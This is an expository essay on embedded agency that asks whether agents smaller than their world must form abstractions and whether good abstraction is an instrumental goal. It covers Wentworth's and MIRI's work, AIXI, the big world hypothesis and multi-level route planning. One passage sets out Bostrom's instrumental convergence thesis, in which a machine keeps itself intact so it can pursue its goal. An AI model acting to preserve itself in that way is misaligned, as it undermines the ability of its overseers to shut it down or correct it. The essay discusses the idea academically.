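# Why agents smaller than their world must form abstractions, and whether good abstraction is an instrumental goal

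## Agents inside their world, and what abstraction means

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on, and is smaller than that environment. People, bacteria and robots are embedded agents, and so are AI systems, which run on physical computers. On the usual view, none of them has room for a complete copy of its world, so each has to work with abstractions, which are descriptions that leave most of the world out. "Table", "traffic jam" and "the pressure in the tyre" are all useful even though they omit a great deal of detail.

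Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, argue that good abstractions help with almost any goal. They conclude that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire them whatever their goals, and may even end up with the same abstractions. If so, people would have some hope of understanding the inner workings of a machine whose goals are nothing like theirs.

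### The agent outside and the agent inside

Most theories of rational action put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can affect his brain.

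The mathematical counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. It considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is more powerful than any of the computable environments it reasons about.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because AIXI assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI is not computable even in the loose sense the theory requires. AIXI's hypotheses then do not include the true environment, so theorems that assume they do no longer apply.

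Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no screen or controller, or at least no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can reason about herself and improve herself, but parts of her can also go wrong. Her decisions are part of the world she is trying to predict. She is also smaller than that world, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. They say these difficulties are entangled, but the need for abstraction comes mostly from her size.

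*Embedded Agency* is deliberately informal. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) is more exact. It models the environment as a computation that can simulate any algorithm, and the agent as one of the things it simulates. Every step of the agent's thinking is therefore part of the environment's computation.

Being inside a world and being smaller than it are separate conditions, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. Vladimir Nesov complained about this in the discussion under adamShimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He observed that two programs can behave identically and differ vastly in length, so a part may well have a longer description than the whole that contains it. The definition at the top therefore includes both conditions, but it doesn't specify how much follows from the difference in size.

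An agent's world model is whatever in the agent lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. It may be an explicit map or something much less structured. The agent's capacity is the memory and computation it has for modelling and planning.

### What an abstraction is

Most of this debate uses an account of abstraction from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he describes an abstraction as leaving out information about a system while still letting one reliably predict some aspects of it.

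A gas in a box consists of a huge number of particles, each with its own position and velocity. If you discard those details and keep only the number of particles, their average energy and a few other summary figures, you can still predict the pressure very precisely.

Another example is a NAND gate, a small circuit whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Physically, it consists of transistors and wires, with voltages that vary continuously. An engineer who uses it in a larger design ignores the exact voltages and treats both 0.01 V and 0.02 V as a logical zero. This nearly always works, but occasionally there is enough noise in the wires to produce a wrong output, and the engineer can't predict this from the logical description.

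A street map of New York omits street widths, potholes, power lines, water mains and building fronts. A reader can still use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Metropolitan Museum and whether roads connect them.

A query is a question about the world that someone uses a model to answer. For example, a reader of the street map may want to know how far apart two places in the city are. She translates this into a question about the distance between two symbols on the map, measures that distance with a ruler, and uses the scale to translate the answer back. When the abstraction works, her answer is close to the one she would have got by walking the route with a measuring wheel.

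One can write the definition down more exactly. Let x be the complete state of the system and f(x) the description that the agent keeps. Then f is an abstraction for a set of queries Q if it meets two conditions:

- f loses something, so that at least two different states x share the same description f(x);
- for every query q in Q there is some rule that takes f(x) and nearly always returns an answer close to the true answer q(x).

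The words "nearly" and "close" are there because most abstractions outside mathematics are a little fuzzy. Replacing "1+1=2" and "2+2=4" with "n+n=2n" is exact, but Wentworth regards such cases as unusual. "Tennis" is more typical. If a friend says she is going to play tennis, you can predict a fair amount about her afternoon, but there will always be activities that are only sort of tennis.

An abstraction is good or bad only relative to Q, the set of queries it is meant to answer. The street map is excellent for a taxi driver but useless to a construction crew that needs to know where it can dig without hitting a water main. The map is accurate, but the crew's query is outside the set it can answer. Similarly, the summary of the gas cannot be used to predict where a particular molecule will be in a second, and the logical description of the gate does not include the exact voltage. The claim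 that agents need good abstractions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which queries the agents have to answer. Since an agent's queries depend at least partly on what it wants, this omission matters most for agents with different goals.

A summary that answers one query about an object may leave out information needed for another. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth held up a water bottle and said that about six numbers suffice to give its position, even though it contains something like a mole of particles (roughly 6 × 10^23). The host, Daniel Filan, replied that one would also need to know whether the lid was open, and Wentworth conceded a few more numbers for the lid. Those extra numbers matter to someone who wants to turn the bottle upside down, even though six are enough for picking it up.

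Abstractions also differ in granularity, or level of detail. Every abstraction sorts the possible states of the world into groups and treats the members of a group as the same. A finer abstraction divides the states into smaller groups, as a street map with house numbers does compared with the same map without them. But a street map and a water-main map of the same district are neither finer nor coarser than one another, because they leave out different things. An agent that needs both maps needs several abstractions, but not necessarily several levels of detail.

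### Instrumental convergence

The other idea comes from the philosophy of AI. Philosophers distinguish an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis suggests that we can still predict some of what such machines would do. It holds that some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

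Self-preservation is the familiar example of an instrumental goal. A machine whose goal is to count sand cannot count any after someone dismantles it, so it has a reason to stay intact even if it does not value existing for its own sake. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi has the same reason.

Bostrom discusses five such convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Abstraction is not among them. The closest is cognitive enhancement, under which he also says agents will tend to value many kinds of information, except when it is irrelevant or not worth the resources needed to get it. The proposal to add accurate abstractions to the list came later and needs a separate argument.

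### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that embedded agents need abstractions may have any of the following in mind:

- The necessity claim: an embedded agent must use abstractions.
- The levels claim: it must use abstractions at more than one level of detail.
- The pursuit claim: agents with almost any goal will acquire, or work to acquire, accurate abstractions.
- The sameness claim: agents with different goals will arrive at largely the same abstractions.

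They sound like successive steps of one argument, and each can in fact be true while the next is false.

An agent can need abstraction without needing more than one level of detail. Wentworth gave Filan the example of the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. At its scale, any single measurement of the surrounding sugar is very noisy, so it keeps a running record in molecules on its surface, which carry more phosphate groups when the concentration has been rising and fewer when it has been falling. While the trend is upward, the bacterium keeps swimming. When the trend turns downward, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they soon all gather around it. A single cell could not plausibly represent the position of every sugar molecule in the tray, so it has to abstract if it is to model its surroundings at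 all. But for this task it needs only one coarse variable, whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, at one level of detail.

Suppose that every robot in a warehouse has so little memory that it must plan its route on a coarse map of the aisles and pick up boxes with a fine model of the shelf in front of it. The levels claim is true of these robots. But the manufacturer installed both models, and no robot tries to improve them, even after someone moves the shelves and the aisle map is out of date. An agent that must use abstractions therefore need not seek better ones, and the ones it uses need not be accurate. The pursuit claim is false of these robots, and it would still be false if they were given a hundred different goals.

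A whole population of agents could pursue good abstractions without ever converging on the same ones. For example, a plumber and a courier who work in the same city might each take great care to map it accurately. The plumber maps the pipes and the courier maps the streets, so each leaves out most of what the other includes.

The later claims do not depend on the earlier ones either. A computer with enough room to store the position and velocity of every particle in a box of gas might still predict the pressure from the summary figures, because that is much quicker. Abstraction would be useful to it but not necessary. So the pursuit claim could be true even if the necessity claim were false, and evidence for one of the four claims is not automatically evidence for the others.

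The claims also differ in strength. The necessity and levels claims say "must", so they need a proof or something like one. They are interesting only for agents that have to do reasonably well at something, since an agent that acts at random needs no world model. The pursuit and sameness claims describe what agents will generally do, so a single example is only weak evidence for or against them.

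### Where the claims came from

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (November 2018) makes both the necessity claim and the levels claim. It is one of the posts by Demski and Garrabrant that became *Embedded Agency*. They write that because the world is bigger than the agent, the agent needs high-level models, such as ones that contain tables and chairs. They then ask how models at different levels fit together. They compare the problem to that of an agent with several probabilistic models of the same world, each with a different level of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to use the less accurate models most of the time and to decide when to switch to a better one. The models do not correspond exactly and may contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant spend only a few paragraphs on this and present it as an open problem that standard probability theory does not account for well.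 They do not argue there that agents with different goals would seek out such models.

Wentworth's 2019 post made abstraction, previously a peripheral topic, central to the subject. He proposed that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solutions to those problems would probably follow from a solution to abstraction. He said explicitly that he was conveying an intuition, not proving anything, but his list of problems to work out made the subject more definite. One is to take a territory and a class of queries, and construct the map that leaves out as much as possible while still answering the queries accurately.

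Wentworth connected abstraction to instrumental convergence in a November 2020 comment on adamShimi's post. He wrote that, to the extent that computation is limited but the universe is local, we should expect optimizers with many different goals to use abstraction internally. An agent with unlimited computation would have no reason to leave anything out. "Local" means that things directly affect only what is near them. Wentworth thinks, as he explained in the AXRP interview, that noise then wipes out most of the information about any small region before it can travel far. An agent that cares about distant things therefore loses little by ignoring the fine detail nearby. Without locality, any detail might matter anywhere, and leaving some out could ruin the agent's predictions.

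This argument would apply equally to an agent outside its world that was short of computing power, so the pursuit claim has a different basis from the necessity claim, even in the writings of the person who did most to connect them. The comment is also only about optimizers with many goals using abstractions. This is a weaker claim than that they would work to acquire accurate ones, although readers may take the word "convergent" to imply the stronger claim.

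The same comment next makes the sameness claim, that the particular abstract model should be relatively insensitive to changes in the goal. Further down the thread, Wentworth added that his own world model is "necessarily" high-level, since he has no direct access to all the low-level physics, and that it "probably" has several levels of abstraction so that he can answer a broad range of queries quickly. This short discussion therefore contains all four claims in some form, stated with varying confidence and hardly any argument.

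## Why an agent smaller than its world must leave things out

The argument for the necessity claim has four steps:

1. The world can be in more states than the agent's memory can.
2. At least two states of the world therefore leave the agent's memory in the same state, and the agent cannot tell them apart.
3. To do well at most tasks, the agent still has to answer some queries about the world reliably.
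4. An agent that does well therefore keeps a description that loses information but answers those queries, which is what "abstraction" means here.

The first step is nearly automatic for an embedded agent. If anything outside the agent can vary while the agent stays the same, then the whole world, including the agent, has more states than the agent does. The second step is arithmetic, but it is difficult to get from there to the conclusion.

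### Counting states

Twenty coins on a table, each showing heads or tails, have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible arrangements. An agent with 5 bits of memory has only 2^5 = 32 memory states, so each state has to represent 32,768 arrangements on average. No matter how the agent uses its memory, it can recover the full arrangement for at most 32 of them.

Yet 5 bits are enough to store the exact number of heads, since that has only 21 possible values (0 to 20). An agent that stores this number knows whether heads outnumber tails, and how much it would win if each head paid a pound. But it knows very little about any single coin. If it guesses that a given coin shows the majority face, it will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

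The agent could instead remember only the first five coins. It would be right about a randomly chosen coin 62.5% of the time, which is slightly better, but its best guess at the total number of heads would be exactly right only about one time in five. Or it could assign the arrangements to its 32 memory states at random. Each state would then cover a mixture of arrangements that closely resembles the full set, so the agent would know almost nothing about the total or any coin.

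All of these schemes lose at least 15 of the 20 bits, so counting alone cannot tell them apart. Counting establishes the loss of information that an abstraction involves, but not the reliable answers. Nothing in the arithmetic prevents an agent from having a scrambled memory, although such an agent will do badly. The necessity claim is therefore conditional: if a small agent succeeds at a task that depends on facts about the world, then it has kept the right information for that task. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* bridges the gap by observing that there would be no point in building a map that predicted nothing. This is a good reason for a map-maker to choose carefully, but it is not a proof that every small agent has done so. (How much detail to give up for a given loss of accuracy is a question for rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory.)

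### Room for every possible world

Meeting the traditional ideal of rational belief takes much more memory than storing a single description of the world. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every way the world might be and updates them as evidence comes in. Recording one arrangement of the coins takes 20 bits. Recording which arrangements are still possible can take one bit per arrangement, which is more than a million bits, even before the agent assigns any probabilities. Some beliefs, such as "all arrangements are equally likely", take much less memory, but the agent's beliefs may not be that simple after it updates on the evidence.

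Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem as one of realizability, the assumption that the agent assigns the true environment a nonzero prior probability. An agent with no room for the true description of its world cannot satisfy this assumption, at least if its hypotheses are meant to be complete descriptions.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "two thirds" and each tail halves them, so the odds wander up and down forever. At some points the agent will be almost certain of one false hypothesis, and later almost certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of oscillation among the possible consequences of losing realizability. The agent's probabilities may also fail to match actual frequencies, and it may misjudge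 averages, hidden variables and causes.

One guarantee still holds if we score the agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it started with probability p on some hypothesis, its total score will never fall more than log(1/p) below that hypothesis's score, however long it runs. With two hypotheses at one half each, the gap is at most one bit. But both hypotheses are wrong, and the guarantee only ensures that the agent predicts about as well as the better one.

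Coarser hypotheses can sometimes restore realizability. An agent that reasons only about the number of heads among the 20 coins has 21 hypotheses, one of which is true. This is less certain to work for things that change over time, because details the agent leaves out may affect what happens next, as noise in the wires occasionally affects a logic gate's output.

### Worlds that fit into a small description

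The counting argument depends on how many states are possible, not on how many objects there are. Suppose the first five coins fall freely and each later group of five copies them exactly. There are still 20 coins on the table, but only 32 possible arrangements, so 5 bits can hold any of them without loss. Wentworth allows in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* that a territory might have enough symmetry for a smaller map to represent it perfectly. He thinks this probably won't apply to most real systems, and gives the position of every atom in the streets of New York as an example. That seems right, but it is a judgement about our world, not a theorem about embedded agents.

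A more interesting exception is a world with simple laws and a simple beginning. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each of which is live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The law fits in one sentence, and the starting pattern may have only a handful of live cells. An agent could store both in a small memory and so have a complete and exact description of a world far larger than itself. The counting argument doesn't apply here, because the law and the starting pattern allow only one history. Nesov's observation that a whole may have a shorter description than one of its parts applies to this kind of world.

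But the agent might still be unable to predict what will happen. The state of a cell after 100 steps can depend on every cell within 100 squares of it in each direction, which is 201 × 201 = 40,401 cells. After 1,000 steps the number is about four million. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions but can infer their consequences only very approximately. They call its remaining doubt logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what it already believes.

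Such an agent needs abstractions because it is short of time, even though its memory can hold the full description. Whether it can find any depends on the world. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, connects abstraction with what he calls pockets of reducibility, aspects of a process that one can predict without working through every step. For example, a glider in the Game of Life is a five-cell pattern that moves one square diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it will be 100 squares away along the diagonal if it doesn't run into anything. When a process has no such shortcut for a given question, the agent has to do the computation or go without the answer.

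Logical uncertainty also makes it hard to say what the agent ought to believe in the meantime. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If the agent starts from a computable assignment and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth like those of the agent with the fair coin. It also has trouble testing hypotheses about the physical world, because it can't credit a hypothesis for a successful prediction if it hasn't been able to work out what the hypothesis predicted. Garrabrant and colleagues made an early attempt at a better standard in 2016 with "logical induction", which requires only that the agent can't be exploited by bets that are quick to compute.

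So there are possible worlds in which a small agent can have a complete model. In the most symmetrical ones, the necessity claim may be false. In the others, the agent can describe the world completely but still has to leave things out of its calculations.

### A model of everything includes the modeller

An agent outside its world can get around the counting argument by adding memory. If 5 bits are too few for 20 coins, 20 bits are enough. MIRI gave a separate reason why this won't work for an embedded agent, which is part of its environment. A complete model of the environment would have to contain a complete model of the agent, which would take up as much room as the agent itself and leave no space for anything else. If the agent adds 20 bits to hold the coins, the world it is trying to model also grows by 20 bits.

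This argument assumes that a self-model is a second copy of the agent, stored somewhere inside the first. Computer scientists know that it needn't be. Consider the following instruction:

Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words will reproduce the whole text. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, there is a program e that does what f(e) does. If f turns each program x into a program that prints x, then e prints its own text. The same theorem yields von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that builds a copy of itself from a description. Kleene published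 the theorem in 1938, before there were computers to run such programs, and *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that his proof in effect constructed a self-reproducing program.

A program can also consult its own text without storing a duplicate. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) builds a set of tiles that simulates itself this way. When the simulated machine needs a bit of its own program, its reading head moves to where that bit is already written. Wentworth similarly suggests that a map containing itself could be a data structure with a pointer to itself, which a user would follow only when necessary. Demski and Garrabrant themselves use quining elsewhere in their survey, where an agent and its universe refer to each other's source code.

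The self-containment argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. An agent can have access to every detail of how it is built, but it generally cannot foresee all of its own behaviour. If it tries to predict its next action by simulating itself, the simulated agent must also simulate itself, and so on, so the agent never reaches a prediction. Stopping after a few layers gives only an approximate prediction, and each layer takes time and memory. An agent could also decide to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, which would make any prediction it reaches wrong. Even if a perfect self-model took no time or memory, the agent would still have to represent the rest of the world, where the counting argument applies as before.

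### When the world reacts to the map

Even an agent with unlimited memory would have difficulty modeling a world that responds to its model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of a road that is still being built. The construction crew will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map will be false, much as the sentence "This sentence is not true" cannot consistently be true.

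In Wentworth's version, a troll in the department of transportation could regularly check Google's traffic map of New York and close whichever roads would make it most inaccurate. The map can also become inaccurate without malice. If it shows that one route is clear and thousands of drivers take it, the route fills up.

Sometimes a prediction remains correct even after people hear it and react. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two routes and try to avoid traffic, so that a forecast of x cars on the first route leads 1,000 − x drivers to take it. A forecast of 200 cars would be wrong, because 800 drivers would then take that route, but a forecast of 500 would be correct.

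Where no single prediction works, Wentworth proposes that the map-maker randomise. Google could recommend different routes to different drivers at random and so reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is likewise for each player to pick each move with probability one third, so that knowing a player's strategy doesn't help the opponent.

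This is at best a partial solution. Suppose the troll can close only one of two roads, and the map says which one will stay open. If the troll has to choose before the map-maker tosses a coin, the map will be right half the time. But Wentworth's troll reads the finished map first, so tossing a coin doesn't help.

In the comments, Demski suggested that probability may be the wrong tool when a reasoner has to treat something as random because it depends on the reasoner's own belief about it, since this might be fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty. He also complained that equilibrium analysis does not explain how a reasoner would find the equilibrium. Wentworth was more confident that the answer would look like probability.

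The most general solution that Demski and Garrabrant describe uses reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines, including machines that use the same oracle, and randomise their answers wherever a definite one would create a paradox. Agents with access to such an oracle can reason about each other without contradiction, but they also need unlimited processing power. The solution therefore gives up the limits that made embedded agents interesting.

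This means that an embedded agent can reliably answer fewer queries than its memory and computing power alone would suggest. It is not an argument for abstraction as such. Leaving out detail would not help the mapper of the unfinished road unless she left out the route altogether and predicted only that there would be a road.

### The big world hypothesis

A small agent may still do perfectly well if its task needs little information, as the agent that had to count heads did. Abstraction worsens the agent's performance only if the task needs more information than the agent can handle. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, have a hypothesis to that effect.

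*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) aims to create agents that interact with a "vastly more complex world". Khurram Javed, then a PhD student at the University of Alberta, stated the idea more precisely in a March 2023 talk. According to Amii (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, he argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and that the agent cannot represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, even after seeing unlimited data. Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote this up in 2024 as the big world hypothesis.

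This claim is stronger than the counting argument, because it says that the right way to act, and not only the world, is too complicated for the agent. It is also less certain, and Javed claims it only for "many problems". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls it obvious that the world is massively more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. This is a good argument about the world, because if the world contains two agents with a billion bits of memory each, neither has room for a full description of both. Whether it extends to policies depends on how much the other agents matter to the task. To adapt Sutton's example, someone who wants to sell a company to investors may care a great deal about what the investors are thinking, while the *E. coli* bacterium from earlier can find sugar without any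 such knowledge.

Sutton concludes that since the agent's approximations will be severe, it should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. He and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

### An agent made of its environment

Earlier studies of big worlds limited the agent by hand, for example by restricting how much data it could store or giving it a small neural network. Alex Lewandowski and four colleagues object in *The World Is Bigger!*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, that such limits are often arbitrary and rule out making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead derive the limit from the agent's place inside its environment.

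The paper's "universal-local" environment is computationally universal, so it can simulate any algorithm. It is also uniformly local, which means that every cell changes according to the same rule, and the rule depends only on a finite neighbourhood of the cell. The Game of Life is an example. At any time only a finite number of cells contain anything, but this number has no upper bound.

The agent is an automaton, a simple machine that occupies some of the environment's cells. Separate cells hold its input, output and internal state, and the environment's own rule updates them all. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if everything affecting the internal state over a given number of steps comes in through the input cells, then the automaton is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning agent with a policy, a memory and a partially observable environment. So the usual model of an agent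 interacting with an environment can still describe an agent that is part of its environment, at least when this condition holds.

They next show that the automaton's capacity is always limited, because it has a finite number of internal states while its environment can carry out any computation. If its input never changes, an automaton with 32 internal states must fall into a cycle of at most 32 steps, so it can't produce a pattern that takes 33 steps to repeat. A larger automaton can produce longer patterns, but every automaton has some behaviour it can't produce. They also note in the proof that the automaton cannot be arbitrarily small, so it cannot read or write arbitrarily small parts of its surroundings, and that the environment may need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton. So in general, the automaton cannot observe and process the world at the world's own level of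 detail or speed.

This finite limit matters only to an agent that would benefit from more capacity, so Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a goal for which more always helps. They call it interactivity. Let K(s) be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence s, and K(s | r) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it is given r. If the agent's behaviour is the sequence of its observations and actions, then

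interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that acts completely at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future and the two terms cancel. An agent scores highly only if its future is complex but largely predictable from its past.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent of capacity C can achieve lies between αC and C, up to a constant, where α is a fraction below one. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and part to search possible futures. They derive the upper bound from the fact that an automaton of capacity C cannot generate a sequence much more complex than C. This step seems to have a gap, because the agent's behaviour includes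 its observations, which normally come from the environment and might be more complex than anything the agent could generate. The step is safest for an agent that observes only its own actions.

Nobody can compute K in general, so the practical version uses prediction error instead. Two copies of a predictor forecast the agent's future behaviour. One copy is frozen and the other keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The agent therefore does best if it keeps moving into behaviour that it can't yet predict but can soon learn to predict. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

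The second result depends heavily on the choice of objective, because once the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero by definition. In the version of the proof for automata, an agent has stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again. This definition is very strict, since a machine that only keeps count of the time has not stopped learning. The proof shows that some goals require endless adaptation from agents of any size, but not that finding food or proving theorems is such a goal.

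### The experiments, and whether they bear on abstraction

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested which learning systems can keep up a high score. They removed the external environment, so the agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step, the policy planned 10 actions ahead, took one training step towards higher interactivity and then acted. The predictor then learned from the result. The predictor was always linear, so it could only take weighted sums of its inputs. The policy was a neural network of up to four layers. One version used linear layers, and the other used ReLU, a common operation that sets negative numbers to zero, which lets a network represent more complicated functions.

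The linear network sustained its interactivity while the ReLU network collapsed. The linear network had learned to produce actions in a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could predict only briefly unless it kept learning. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network improved its score slightly. Deepening it helped much more, though the score then fluctuated more.

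This test is small and rather artificial. Training a four-layer network through 10 planned steps is like training one with 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU network failed. The linear predictor may also have favoured a linear policy. The result suggests that standard networks can fail to keep adapting, and it fits the claim that larger agents can achieve more interactivity. But the agents had no world to model, so the test provides no evidence about how agents model a world bigger than themselves.

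*The World Is Bigger!* therefore supports the necessity claim only in part. Its limit on capacity makes the counting argument more rigorous, and the point about small parts and slow simulation shows that an embedded agent usually has to work with a picture coarser than the world itself. This means the agent loses information, but the paper does not show that what remains will answer useful queries, and interactivity does not reward the agent for keeping information that does. Lewandowski and colleagues say that interactivity, unlike some kinds of curiosity, does not aim at an accurate model of the world. They speculate, but have not proved, that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour at or below that level, including the behaviour that earns the most reward.

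An agent that continually adapts to its surroundings still uses abstractions. A traveller with room in her bag for only one map could carry a detailed plan of the city she is in and exchange it for another at each station. She would never need a coarse map of the whole country to find her hotel. But each plan omits nearly everything about the country, and countless different states of the country are compatible with it, so it is an abstraction for queries about the city. Because it leaves out places instead of detail, it is not enough when she has to decide which city to visit next.

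## Why one level of detail is not enough

The levels claim is that embedded agents in general must use abstractions at more than one level of detail. For example, a traveller who carries one city plan at a time can find her hotel, but the plan won't help her choose a route to an address on the other side of the country. A map of the whole country that showed every street would be far too big for her bag. She can instead carry a coarse map of the country and a detailed plan of one city.

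Demski and Garrabrant base this claim on limited processing power, but leave open how an agent should switch between its models, translate between them and handle contradictions between them.

### Planning a route on two maps

Suppose a country has 100 cities with 1,000 streets each, and a courier has to drive from a street in one city to a street in another. A computer can plan her route by searching outwards from the start, street by street, until it reaches the destination. If the destination is far away, the computer may have to examine nearly all 100,000 streets.

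It could use two maps instead. On the coarse map each city is a single node, so choosing a sequence of cities means searching at most 100 nodes. The computer then searches the first city for a way out to the motorway, and the last city for a way from the motorway to the address. Each search covers at most 1,000 nodes, so the total is at most 2,100, about 48 times fewer than before. A third level can reduce this further. If each city consists of 10 districts of 100 streets, and main roads link the districts, the total falls to 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 320.

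These savings depend on the roads, because the figure of 2,100 assumes that motorways bypass the cities in between. The total rises to 7,100 if the courier has to cross five of those cities by street, and to 100,100 if her route runs through all 100, which is slightly worse than using the street map alone. Making the coarse map also takes effort, which may exceed the effort saved unless the map is used for many trips.

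The route may not be the shortest either, because the coarse map treats every street in a city as the same place. The route might take a courier who lives on the northern edge out by the southern motorway, which is 5 km shorter, even though she has to drive an extra 15 km across the city to reach it.

A cleverer search of the street map would narrow the gap, for example by always trying the streets that lead towards the destination first. But a compass direction is a very coarse description of where the destination is, so this planner arguably uses two levels as well.

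### When the coarse plan fails

Suppose a river divides the first city. The courier starts on the west bank, and the motorway in her plan is on the east bank. If an ordinary street is closed, the search of the city's streets will find a way round it without changing the coarse plan. If the only bridge is closed, the search will find no way to the motorway. The computer then has to remove that link from the coarse map and choose a new sequence of cities, perhaps starting with a road that leaves from the west bank.

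The coarse map looks the same whether the bridge is open or closed, so something else has to prompt the courier to consult the finer one. A failed prediction can do this, as when the plan implies that she will reach the motorway in 20 minutes and after 40 she is still in the city. So can a question that the coarse map can't answer, such as how to get round the barrier in front of her.

She could also check that the bridge is open before setting out. If there is a 1% chance that it is closed, and finding this out on arrival would delay her by three hours, then she loses 1.8 minutes on average by not checking, so a one-minute check is worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.1%, the average loss is about 11 seconds and she should just go. But to work this out she needs to know how often her coarse map is wrong, and the calculation itself takes time.

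It is fairly easy here to translate from the coarse map to the fine one: "go to the next city" becomes "reach the eastern motorway junction". Translating the other way is harder. With the bridge closed, drivers on the east bank can still reach the next city as before, but drivers on the west bank can't. No single change to the city's links is right for both groups, so the computer has to split the city into two nodes. The city worked as one node only because drivers could easily get from any street in it to any other.

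Some contradictions between levels are harmless. If the coarse map gives a distance as 300 km and the street map gives 304 km, neither needs revising. But if a link on one map is missing from the other, one of them may be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant make the same distinction, and note that the error may be in either the higher-level or the lower-level model. The more detailed map could be the wrong one if, for example, it is ten years out of date.

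An agent would face some of these problems even without different levels of detail. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a construction crew that needs both a street map and a water-main map to decide where to dig. The crew has to work out which point on one map corresponds to which point on the other.

### Why the world often permits this

The two-map method works because each city's streets have many connections to one another and few to the streets of other cities. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and artificial intelligence, thought much of the world is like this. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the other parts affect it only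 through their overall condition.

His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through and whose inside walls, between the rooms, are good insulators. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, each with its own thermometer. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot from one another. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

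For example, suppose temperature differences within a room halve every 10 minutes, and differences between rooms halve every 10 hours. After two hours, two cubicles in the same room that started 8 degrees apart will differ by about 0.002 degrees, while two rooms that started 8 degrees apart will still differ by about 7. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough.

The right level of detail therefore depends on the query. To predict a cubicle's temperature five minutes from the start, an agent needs readings from the other cubicles in that room. To predict the temperature that evening, it needs only one reading per room, and to predict it a month later, only one average for the whole building. An agent that has to answer all three queries can use three levels. At each level, it ignores only differences that will have evened out by the time it is predicting, or influences that won't yet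 have had time to matter.

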